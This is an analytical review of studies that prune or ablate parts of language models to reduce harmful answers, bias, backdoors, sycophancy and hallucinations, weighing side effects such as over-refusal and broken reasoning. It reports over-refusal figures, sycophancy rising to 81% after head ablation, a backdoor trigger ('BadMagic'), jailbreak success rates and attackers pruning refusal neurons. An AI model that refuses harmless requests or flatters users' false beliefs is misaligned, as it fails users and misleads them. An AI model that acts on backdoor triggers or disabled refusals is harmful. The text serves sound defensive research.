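An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, proposed that the compact set of harmful-answer weights explains emergent misalignment. The later results count against this, because deleting those weights only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by less than deleting weights chosen to reduce it.

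Orgad and colleagues describe their findings as "insight rather than a deployable defense". A practical version would have to work on larger models, fit in with existing safety training and deal with the damage to related subjects. Their assessment seems right, given what happened to Llama's financial advice.

### Deleting 3% of the weights

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, present their method as a practical fix. It deletes about 3% of a model's weights, at least 3,000 times the share that Orgad and colleagues deleted. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do a job by themselves. Si and colleagues suppose that some of these produce unsafe answers. Their method has four stages:

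1. They collect the model's own answers to many prompts. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labels each answer safe or unsafe. They sort each group into 32 clusters and take representative examples, all cut to 50 tokens.
2. They score every weight on both groups by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that reach it. Only the tokens of the answer count. This needs no gradients, which saves memory.
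3. They divide each weight's unsafe score by its safe score. A high ratio marks a weight that is more active in unsafe answers. They then use the highest ratios in each weight matrix to rank the matrices.
4. They delete the top 10% of weights in a high-ranking matrix, rescore the model and repeat until about 3% of all its weights are gone.

In the fourth stage, a greedy version always takes the top-ranked matrix. A beam search version keeps five partly pruned models at each step, choosing those that still predict safe answers well but predict unsafe ones badly. On Mistral-7B, the greedy version took 455 seconds and beam search took 2,457.

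Si and colleagues compared both with a one-pass version, which deletes 3% uniformly without rescoring, and with three rival methods. DPO is a form of preference training. Circuit breakers are a fine-tuning method that turns a model's response to harmful requests into nonsense. (This is unrelated to the method of cutting connections in *Circuit Breaking*.) Goal prioritisation adds a long instruction to every prompt telling the model to put safety first. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

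| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Utility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0 | 23.7 | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0 | 100 | 8.16 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0.0 | 59.7 | 7.33 |
| One-pass pruning | 11.2 | 36.3 | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam-search pruning | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

The fall from 22.8% to 1.17% is large and well outside the margin of error. But the utility score, which another language model gave to answers on a set of ordinary questions, fell by 12%, and over-refusal doubled, so the table doesn't support the abstract's claim of "minimal utility loss". One-pass pruning deleted the same share of the weights but left a far lower utility score, 2.70. Much of the damage therefore depends on which weights the developer deletes and whether they rescore between deletions.

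In the row for circuit breakers, the model helped with none of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal test, yet its utility score was slightly higher than the original model's. A utility score based on ordinary questions therefore can't be used to detect over-refusal on borderline ones, even when the model refuses them all.

All the other models Si and colleagues tested also lost utility. Counting a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and a model that handles images, there were eight in total, and the losses ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points. Over-refusal was less consistent:

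| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.67 → 1.00 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 8B, weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2 → 3.67 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Over-refusal fell in the last model, where further fine-tuning had broken the safety training. Circuit breakers barely changed the unsafe rate on the two larger Mistral models, so Si and colleagues probably tuned the method poorly for those models, which makes it a weak baseline.

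Pruning also made Mistral-7B harder to jailbreak. Four automated attacks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against the original model and 0.7% to 22% of the time against the pruned one. Goal prioritisation did better than pruning against three of the four attacks, but it adds 775 tokens to every prompt and slows the model down.

The unsafe rates are uncertain. According to Si and colleagues, Llama Guard catches 69% of unsafe answers in Meta's own tests, so it probably missed some here. It also labelled the scoring data, so pruning may have suppressed the unsafe answers it detects more than those it misses. An answer didn't count as unsafe if it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. That list includes the word "illegal", so a detailed drug recipe that ends by noting the drug is illegal would pass as safe. These problems affect the original model's figures too, so they cast more doubt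 on the exact rates than on the direction of the change.

### A service with 1% harmful traffic

If a company running Mistral-7B receives 100,000 requests and 1% are harmful, it receives 1,000 harmful requests. At the rates in the table, the original model would answer 228 of them unsafely and the pruned model about 12, so pruning would prevent about 216 unsafe answers.

If the over-refusal rates applied to all 99,000 harmless requests, the number refused would rise from about 22,500 to 45,500. That is 107 extra refusals for every unsafe answer prevented, which few companies would accept.

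But this greatly overstates the effect on ordinary requests. The over-refusal test consists of harmless prompts that look like attacks, while most people ask for things like recipes and help with emails. If only 2% of harmless requests look like attacks and the rest get no extra refusals, pruning adds about 461 refusals, or roughly two for each unsafe answer it prevents. If about 0.9% look like attacks, it adds one refusal for each unsafe answer it prevents.

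A company would need to measure the share of borderline requests in its own traffic. A service for nurses or security engineers will have far more of them than one that plans holidays. The company also has to decide how many refusals it would accept to prevent one unsafe answer, which depends on whether that answer is an insult or instructions for a weapon. It has to count the loss of utility separately, because that affects the answers to ordinary questions too.

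### Bias can rise as well as fall

Bias is harder to correct than harmful answers because a model can be biased in either direction. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for neurons that respond to demographic attributes in three small models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. Then they zeroed between 1 and 40 of the most responsive neurons.

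They measured the effect with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that keeps choosing the stereotyped person is biased. Clear questions do contain the answer. Positive scores mean that a model leans towards the stereotype and negative scores that it leans against it. The results for religion in two Llama models were erratic:

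| Model | Neurons zeroed | Bias, ambiguous questions (%) | Bias, clear questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons improved results on ambiguous questions but worsened them on clear ones, while zeroing 40 worsened both. In the 3B model, zeroing 20 neurons was enough to reverse the bias on clear questions. Some of the smaller changes may be noise.

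Martra and colleagues blame how they scored neurons. Their score measures how strongly a neuron responds to a change of attribute, but not in which direction, so it selects both neurons that promote a stereotype and neurons that suppress it. Deleting them together can strengthen or weaken the stereotype in the model's output. Orgad and colleagues' signed scores avoid this particular mistake.

The model's writing changed just as unpredictably. Zeroing five neurons made a story about a police officer approaching a Black man less violent. The officer wanted to search the man, whereas in the original model's story the officer threatened to shoot. Zeroing the same neurons made a story about a Latino family moving house more hostile, and the neighbours started to hate the family. A developer who checked only the first story would have thought the fix worked.

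The 1B model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance across four edits and five tests of general ability. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability rely on separable parts of the network. That may be true, but 40 neurons are only 0.031% of the model's feed-forward neurons, and deleting 40 at random might have done as little harm. The study also left out mathematics and instruction following, because the model's original scores on both were too low to measure a decline.

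Where a developer looks for bias also matters. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for various products and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested higher prices for sellers with names that Americans associate with white people than for sellers with names they associate with Black people, by an average of 0.59 standard deviations.

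Ma and colleagues then zeroed neurons that were influential for the Black-associated names but not for the white-associated ones. They chose the neurons in three ways:

| Where the neurons came from | Remaining gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Nine other products | −0.20 |
| Questions about services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons nearly eliminated the bias when the developer knew the exact question in advance, but more than half of the bias remained when the neurons were chosen using other situations. Pruning attention heads reduced the bias less in every case, and pruning heads chosen using other situations left the gap almost unchanged at −0.57.

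Ma and colleagues infer that racial bias is partly specific to its context. If so, the company that builds a model can't remove all of the bias in advance, and they argue that the law should place some responsibility on whoever puts the model to a particular use. Part of their result could also be explained by the number of neurons deleted. To find neurons that generalise, they kept only those that appeared in all nine sets from other situations, and deleting this smaller group would have a weaker effect even if the bias were the same everywhere. However, only 12% to 16% of the neurons they found in other situations also appeared in the sets for buying a product, which supports their interpretation.

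The study's check for side effects measured only how often the pruned model still named a price within the original model's range, which it did at least 98% of the time. A model could pass this check even if pruning had removed its ability to write code or answer medical questions.

### Removing backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd word, that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a prompt. Someone who trains a model on poisoned data can plant one. Deletion is well suited to backdoors because a developer who knows the trigger can run the same request with and without it and see which neurons activate differently.

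*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an early method for disabling backdoors in image- and speech-recognition networks by removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Pruning cut the backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network, but only from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign network. The paper also points out that an attacker who expects pruning can design a backdoor to survive it.

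*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCNIP, a method for language models that doesn't require the developer to know the trigger. DeCNIP searches for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. These strings don't have to match the trigger exactly. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, and the fragment "gic" still worked on 32%. DeCNIP then finds the neurons that react unusually to the strings and shrinks their weights, which is a scaled ablation.

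Across six models, DeCNIP reduced the backdoors' success rate by more than 95% while changing about 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance in tests of conversation, coding and general instructions. The search for trigger strings is adapted from one that attackers use to jailbreak models without backdoors, so finding a string that works doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

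### What before-and-after scores leave out

Comparing test scores before and after an edit reveals a loss only if it noticeably changes the average. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a pruned model fails all ten on tax law that it used to get right, which lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. For a model that gets about two thirds of the questions right, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the loss would look like chance. Orgad and colleagues discovered the refusals to give financial advice because they suspected a problem with that subject and wrote a test for it.

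A total can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Martra and colleagues zeroed five religion neurons in the 1B Llama model, religious bias on ambiguous questions fell by 1.66 points, but bias across all of BBQ's categories rose by 0.45. Bias must have risen in at least one other category, but the total doesn't show which.

A lower harmfulness score may mean that a model can no longer write harmful answers, or only that it refuses more often. Si and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with its refusals in place, and its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2% after pruning. An attacker who can disable refusal might recover much of the harmful output that pruning seemed to remove. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal themselves, so they could distinguish a loss of ability from an increase in refusals.

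A before-and-after comparison also cannot show that deletion was the best way to get the improvement. In Si and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B, goal prioritisation, a safety instruction, eliminated unsafe answers with an over-refusal rate of 59.7%, while beam-search pruning nearly eliminated them with a rate of 46.0%. A milder safety instruction might have matched pruning on both measures without deleting anything. To find out, a developer would have to try several strengths of each method and compare the methods at the same over-refusal rate.

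## Experiments that switch off attention heads or skip layers

In one study, ablating attention heads made reasoning models refuse far more harmful requests. In another, partially skipping layers slightly reduced false statements. Neither study tested whether the altered models refused harmless requests or became overconfident.

### Heads that suppress refusal

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) investigated why many of these models comply with harmful requests. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vector at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

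In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose during the chain of thought and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed text that closes the chain of thought. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They infer that the models had identified the request as harmful and that something then suppressed the refusal. When they cut the chain of thought short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

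To find the cause, they isolated each head's output at the cliff by setting the other heads in its layer to zero, then gave the result to the probe. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly away from refusal. This test measures only what a head adds directly, so it would miss a head that suppresses refusal by changing what later layers do.

Yin and colleagues then multiplied the outputs of the suppressing heads by a scaling factor, set to 0 in the main experiments, and rescaled the result to keep its overall size stable. Ablating 3% of the heads brought harmful output below 10%. If that means 3% of all heads, it is about 31 heads in a model with 1,024. Before any fix, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of the direct requests in JailbreakBench.

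The scoring may make this result look slightly better than it is. Yin and colleagues counted a response as a refusal whenever Llama Guard did not flag it, so garbled text would count as a success. They also ablated no more than 3% of heads in the text-generation tests, because ablating many more can make a model's output collapse.

The paper includes scores on two reasoning benchmarks, but they belong to a different fix. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on safety examples, choosing the 700 with the largest refusal cliffs from a collection of 40,000:

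| Model and training | Harmful answers, direct requests (%) | Harmful answers, disguised requests (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 32.0 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| 8B, all 40,000 examples | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| 8B, 700 examples | 5.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| 7B, original | 31.2 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
| 7B, all 40,000 examples | 1.0 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
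| 7B, 700 examples | 3.0 | 6.0 | 44.7 | 41.2 |

The 700 examples reduced harmful answers to 6% or less and lowered the score on either benchmark by at most one point. Yin and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the models with ablated heads, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the ablation damaged reasoning.

They acknowledge other limits of ablation. Because of superposition, removing a head may harm unrelated abilities. Self-repair can undo part of the effect, and changing a model's internals while it runs requires special software. They recommend the fine-tuning as more practical, and their results support that.

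Over-refusal is the most obvious side effect to check. A head that suppresses refusal of harmful requests may also suppress refusal of harmless ones that look similar. Deleting that head might make a model decline to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller.

### Deleting the wrong heads for sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) looked for attention heads involved both in sycophancy and in telling true statements from false ones. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed when a user's opinion was wrong instead of right, and again by how much it changed when a statement was false instead of true. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 heads were near the top of both rankings.

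Zeroing the shared set of heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. The heads carried a signal that the user was wrong, which helped the model disagree. Pandey's ranking measures the size of a head's response but not whether the head makes agreement more or less likely. A developer who deleted the top-ranked heads to reduce sycophancy would have nearly tripled it. The scores that Martra and colleagues used to find bias neurons have the same weakness.

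Accuracy at judging facts barely changed in Gemma-2-2B (69% to 70%) and Qwen2.5-32B (68.5% to 67.5%). It stayed at 50% in Qwen3-8B, but this is weaker evidence because, if half of the statements were true, guessing would also score 50% and the score had little room to fall. All three results also show that a factual test can badly miss a change in behaviour, and a developer who checked only facts would have approved the edit to Gemma-2-2B.

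Preference training worked much better as a fix. It cut sycophancy from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained to detect sycophancy were about as good at detecting false statements after the training as before, so the training seems to have changed how the models used the signal without removing it.

There is little evidence on other head-level fixes. Pandey cites work by Huan and colleagues (2025) in which intervening on 12 of 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary rate of false statements. Ma and colleagues were less successful at reducing racial bias when they targeted heads than when they targeted neurons. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) is an early alternative that cuts single connections instead of whole heads.

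### Does refusal depend on a few heads?

Ablation can also remove refusal by accident, and the risk depends on how many parts of a model support refusal. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, 2025) found that refusal relies on a small share of heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, 2024) found that ablating a single head can have a large effect with one method, but that ablating any single head with another method has almost no effect. The two methods also identify mostly different heads as important.

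The choice of ablation method probably explains much of the disagreement, because later layers can compensate for some replacements better than for others. The method used to rank heads matters too. Zhou and colleagues, unlike Huang and colleagues, found the important heads mainly in early layers, and a difference between models can't explain this because both groups studied a 7B Llama 2 chat model.

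However, Zhou and colleagues saw a much larger effect in one of their two main models than in the other. Model size may also matter. Ablating Pandey's shared heads had a clear effect in small models, but at 70 billion weights the same kind of ablation no longer showed that the heads were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other components can do the same job. That result concerns sycophancy, but refusal could follow the same pattern.

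The number of heads ablated can change the result. Ablating one head at a time makes refusal look robust if another head takes over. Ablating many can make the model incoherent, and a harmfulness test may then score its nonsense as safe. Two studies of the same model can therefore disagree about how concentrated refusal is, even if both measured it correctly. A developer who ablates heads for any purpose needs to test refusal again on the edited model, because they can't reliably tell from published lists of important heads which ones are safe to remove.

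### Training that spreads refusal more widely

Several groups have tried to make refusal less dependent on a few components. They disable some components while training the model to refuse, so that the remaining ones have to be trained to produce refusals, and then switch the disabled ones back on.

Huang and colleagues switched off a random half of the attention heads while training on harmful requests, and none while training on ordinary ones. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers switched off more heads. The trained models also resisted prompt-based jailbreaks. Across four kinds of attack, the original models gave harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. Three of the trained models did so at most 2% of the time, and the fourth, Qwen2-7B, between 0.7% and 21%.

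The side effects were modest. The largest drop in a test score was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on the science test ARC-Challenge. Over-refusal rose by two points in that model and fell slightly in the other three. But Huang and colleagues mainly compare the trained models with the originals, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from switching off heads and how much from extra safety training.

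Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, applied the idea to neurons. They ranked the neurons most involved in refusal and disabled them gradually during preference training, starting with the most important. The table gives results before and after training. The attack score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how harmful the answers are when an attacker prunes neurons to disable refusal:

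| Model | Pruning attack score | Success of ten prompt-based jailbreaks (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Largest benchmark loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 | 2.25 (HellaSwag) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 | 3.67 (ARC-Challenge) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 | 3.15 (MMLU) |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 | 1.18 (HellaSwag) |

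This study separates the effect of disabling neurons from the effect of the extra training. In Gemma-2-2B, the same training without disabling any neurons lowered the attack score from 0.71 to 0.52, and disabling random neurons lowered it to 0.50. The full method lowered it to 0.23. Extra training alone therefore accounts for about 40% of the improvement.

The low over-refusal figures may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of borderline questions. They come from 100 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program, and the training data included 150 questions from the same collection. Fine-tuning with circuit breakers led to refusals of every harmless prompt in Si and colleagues' test but only 4% here, where the training data had included all the questions in the collection.

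In *Mask2Shield*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026) disabled refusal-related neurons only while training the model to refuse. In the same training step, they trained the complete model to match the original model's answers to harmless requests. Across ten models, an attacker who searched for refusal neurons again after training succeeded on 1 to 44 of 313 harmful prompts, compared with 80 to 279 before training. Pruning more neurons didn't help the attacker much. In one trained model, pruning 10% of the neurons left no coherent answers.

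The effect on ability varied between models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, accuracy fell from 33.2% to 26.5% in Gemma-7B but rose from 73.6% to 79.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Ying and colleagues left out the part of the training that preserves harmless answers, the three models they checked gave responses containing refusal phrases to between 27 and 73 of 100 maths problems, compared with none when that part was included. Training a model to refuse with fewer components can evidently teach it to refuse harmless requests too, unless the training also includes such requests.

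Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, and Ying and colleagues didn't test them either. These methods may still help a developer who plans to delete something else, because an edit that accidentally removes a few refusal neurons should then do less damage. But the same redundancy could make an unwanted behaviour harder to delete.

### How DeLask weakens layers

DeLask (decoder layer skipping) is a method for reducing hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) first removed layers from the second half of LLaMA3-8B. Removing certain deep layers improved the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers concluded that those layers were introducing errors, so they designed DeLask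 to weaken such layers for each token.

It works in five steps:

1. After each layer j, DeLask applies the model's final output matrix to the running total hⱼ. This gives pⱼ, the probabilities the model would assign to the next token if it stopped there.
2. It subtracts the previous layer's probabilities to find what the layer changed: Δⱼ = pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁.
3. It compares that change with the previous one using cosine similarity: cⱼ = (Δⱼ · Δⱼ₋₁) / (‖Δⱼ‖ ‖Δⱼ₋₁‖). Li and colleagues call cⱼ the "driftance value". It is 1 if both changes point the same way and −1 if the second exactly reverses the direction of the first.
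4. It flags the layer if cⱼ falls below a threshold, which is −0.15 in the best configuration.
5. It replaces a flagged layer's output with a blend: αhⱼ + (1 − α)hⱼ₋₁. The weight α is σ(βcⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly α responds to the drift.

In a 32-layer model, DeLask does this for layers 15 to 30. It leaves out the last layer because the output matrix was trained to take that layer's output as input.

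Since hⱼ is hⱼ₋₁ plus the layer's update, the blend equals hⱼ₋₁ plus α times the update. DeLask is therefore a scaled ablation of whole layers. Li and colleagues intended to weaken layers with larger reversals more, but at their chosen β of 0.01, α is between 0.497 and 0.500 for every flagged layer, so each one loses about half its update.

The drift measure doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. Suppose one layer moves probability from "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and the next moves some of it back. The second layer is correcting an error, yet its drift is −1, so DeLask would halve the correction. The measure also ignores size, so moving back 1% of the probability gives the same drift as moving back 20%.

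Li and colleagues justify the measure by comparing a transformer's layers to steps of gradient descent, which improves a solution a little at a time. They treat a reversal as a step in the wrong direction, but a reversal can also correct a previous step that went too far. Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between neighbouring layers of Llama 3 models, which suggests that many reversals are normal. However, they measured these corrections in the running total, not in token probabilities.

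### Seventeen more correct answers

DeLask improved LLaMA3-8B on all nine benchmark scores that Li and colleagues report. These are six of them:

| Benchmark | Ordinary decoding (%) | DeLask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct option (MC1) | 39.72 | 41.74 |
| TruthfulQA, probability on true options (MC2) | 57.10 | 58.76 |
| FACTOR, news | 67.47 | 68.56 |
| MMLU | 65.25 | 65.43 |
| TriviaQA | 71.61 | 72.65 |
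| GSM8K | 54.89 | 55.42 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the two-point gain on MC1 is about 17 more correct answers. Ying and colleagues give a standard error of about 1.7 points for scores near 42% on this test, nearly as large as the gain.

Both versions answered the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 17 wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 67 became right and 50 became wrong, the net gain would be the same, but a difference that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Li and colleagues don't report these counts.

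They also tried nine settings of the threshold and β on TruthfulQA itself, and the headline result is from the best one. All nine beat ordinary decoding on MC1, but the average gain was only about 0.9 points, or eight questions. On MC2, three of the nine did worse than ordinary decoding.

Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 changes α by little more than 0.001, so the two versions of the model are almost identical. Yet their MC1 scores were 41.74% and 40.37%, a difference of about 11 questions. If such a small change can shift the score by about 11 correct answers, the extra 17 are weak evidence that DeLask makes a model more truthful.

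The pattern across benchmarks is better evidence of some benefit, and a small real improvement seems likely. DeLask also improved eight of nine scores for LLaMA2-7B, and the gains were about one or two points on FACTOR, the only benchmark that Li and colleagues didn't use to compare settings.

It is less certain whether this would carry over to newer models. Li and colleagues tested four rival methods that also change how a model generates text without retraining it. Two improved LLaMA2-7B on MC1, but all four made LLaMA3-8B worse.

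### Damage from starting too early

DeLask normally starts near the middle of the model. Li and colleagues also tried other starting layers in LLaMA3-8B, and the damage from starting early was much greater than any of the gains:

| First layer that DeLask can weaken | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | TriviaQA (%) | CoQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 54.89 | 53.33 | 71.61 | 67.40 | 65.25 |
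| 4 | 37.24 | 46.84 | 63.76 | 62.89 | 60.17 |
| 8 | 45.31 | 49.95 | 68.43 | 64.23 | 62.48 |
| 12 | 53.14 | 52.13 | 70.58 | 67.63 | 65.28 |
| 16 | 55.42 | 54.10 | 72.65 | 68.05 | 65.43 |
| 24 | 55.02 | 53.43 | 71.37 | 67.76 | 65.39 |

Starting at layer 4 reduced the model's accuracy by about a third on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that take several steps to solve, but by only five points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Starting at layer 12 gave slightly higher scores than ordinary decoding on MMLU and CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, but lowered the GSM8K score by almost two points. A developer who chose the starting layer using only MMLU and CoQA could have accepted a setting that made the model worse at maths.

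DeLask changes the layers that determine a model's final probabilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that skipping the last layer causes miscalibration, but they didn't measure calibration after weakening the others. A model could choose the right answer slightly more often and still become more overconfident about its wrong answers.

DeLask's effect on refusal is also untested. It weakens the middle and upper layers, where Huang and colleagues found most of the heads that refusal relies on. Yin and colleagues found that the heads that suppress refusal are also in the deeper layers, so DeLask could make a model refuse less or more.

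The DeLask experiments also did not test long reasoning. A GSM8K solution is usually a few sentences long, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. DeLask can weaken a different set of layers at each token, and a mistake early in the chain of thought can spoil everything that follows.

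## How reasoning fails as more of a model is removed

Most studies of safety fixes test only one or a few edited models. Engineers who prune models to save computation often remove parts in stages and test the model after each one, so their experiments show how damage grows and which abilities fail first. In most of these experiments, long reasoning fails well before multiple-choice scores fall.

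The comparison with safety fixes is imperfect. Engineers delete the parts that look least important, whereas a safety fix deletes parts because they help cause a behaviour, and those parts may also matter for many other tasks. Safety fixes can also be much smaller. Orgad and colleagues deleted about one weight in 100,000, while a single layer of an 8-billion-weight model holds nearly 3% of its weights. The exact amounts of deletion at which these models failed therefore don't apply to safety fixes, but the order in which abilities failed is more likely to.

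### Removing one to three layers

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they can write more before answering, an effect called test-time scaling. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, tested whether it survives the loss of a few layers. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, a model trained on 1,000 long worked solutions, and removed layers in three ways:

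- ShortGPT removes the layers that change the direction of the running total least, as measured by cosine similarity.
- Reverse-order pruning removes layers from the end of the model but keeps the last one.
- LaCo merges similar layers into one by combining their weights.

As ShortGPT removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slowly. But accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition, was near zero once 10% of the layers were removed.

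The cost of the first layer is less clear. Wang and colleagues' introduction describes a collapse on AIME24 after one layer, but their detailed results are milder. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores across the three methods:

| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | One layer removed (%) | Two layers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| 2,048 | 35.9 | 10.7 |
| 8,192 | 44.8 | 14.8 |

Other runs at the longest limit had accuracies of 43% to 48% with one layer removed and 14% to 18% with two removed. For comparison, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra, 2026) reports 57% to 62% for lightly pruned copies of Qwen3-8B that performed about as well as the original. Accuracy therefore seems to fall by about a quarter when one layer is removed, and to collapse only when two are removed, falling by about three quarters.

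The averaged scores also differ widely between pruning methods. After very light fine-tuning, the copies missing one layer scored 57% with reverse-order pruning, 43% with ShortGPT and 17% with LaCo. The s1.1-7B model was more fragile. Removing one layer damaged it substantially, and with two removed, longer reasoning stopped helping.

Choosing a safe layer to remove is difficult. When Wang and colleagues removed each layer in turn, nearly every one mattered for AIME24. ShortGPT's choice also depended on the data used to score the layers. It would first remove layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B when scoring with books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 when scoring with maths problems from MATH500. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, a layer can look arbitrarily unimportant by cosine similarity, the measure ShortGPT uses, and still be crucial, so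 it is safer to remove the layer and measure the loss of accuracy.

### Many scattered weights or one whole layer

The share of weights deleted is a poor measure of the risk. Monjur and colleagues tested the same two models with the same limits on reasoning, but deleted individual weights throughout the network. Deleting 10% or 20% of the weights mostly left long reasoning intact, while removing one layer, less than 4% of the weights, caused clear damage. Some pruned copies beat the originals, though this may be chance on a test as small as AIME24.

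The one exception was deleting the smallest 20% of weights in every layer, which left s1.1-7B with 64% on MATH500. Choosing weights by both their size and how strongly their inputs are activated left it with 81%, and deleting the smallest weights but taking more from some layers than others left it with 80%. A fix that deletes scattered weights can evidently do much less damage than one that removes whole layers, as long as the weights are well chosen. Testing long reasoning is therefore more urgent for methods like DeLask, which weaken whole layers.

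### Repetitive loops

Pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. One AIME24 problem is to find the smallest prime p whose square divides n⁴ + 1 for some n, and then the smallest such n. With one layer removed, s1.1-7B correctly found that p is 17, then repeated "Therefore, 17 divides 83521-17" until it ran out of tokens.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. The table shows the share of looping answers before and after each method removed one layer:

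| Model | Original (%) | ShortGPT (%) | Reverse-order (%) | LaCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 30 | 83 | 97 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 40 | 53 | 3 |

Loops can't be the whole explanation, because the LaCo copy of Qwen3-8B hardly looped and still had the lowest accuracy of the three after light fine-tuning. Penalising tokens that had already appeared didn't help. With one layer removed, the strongest penalty Wang and colleagues tried cut average accuracy from 48% to 12%.

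Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the models by fine-tuning them on worked solutions. Adjusting all the weights on 10,000 examples worked best. This helped considerably in models missing two or three layers, but accuracy stayed far below the original, and the gap widened as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers acknowledge that retraining on a much larger scale might still work.

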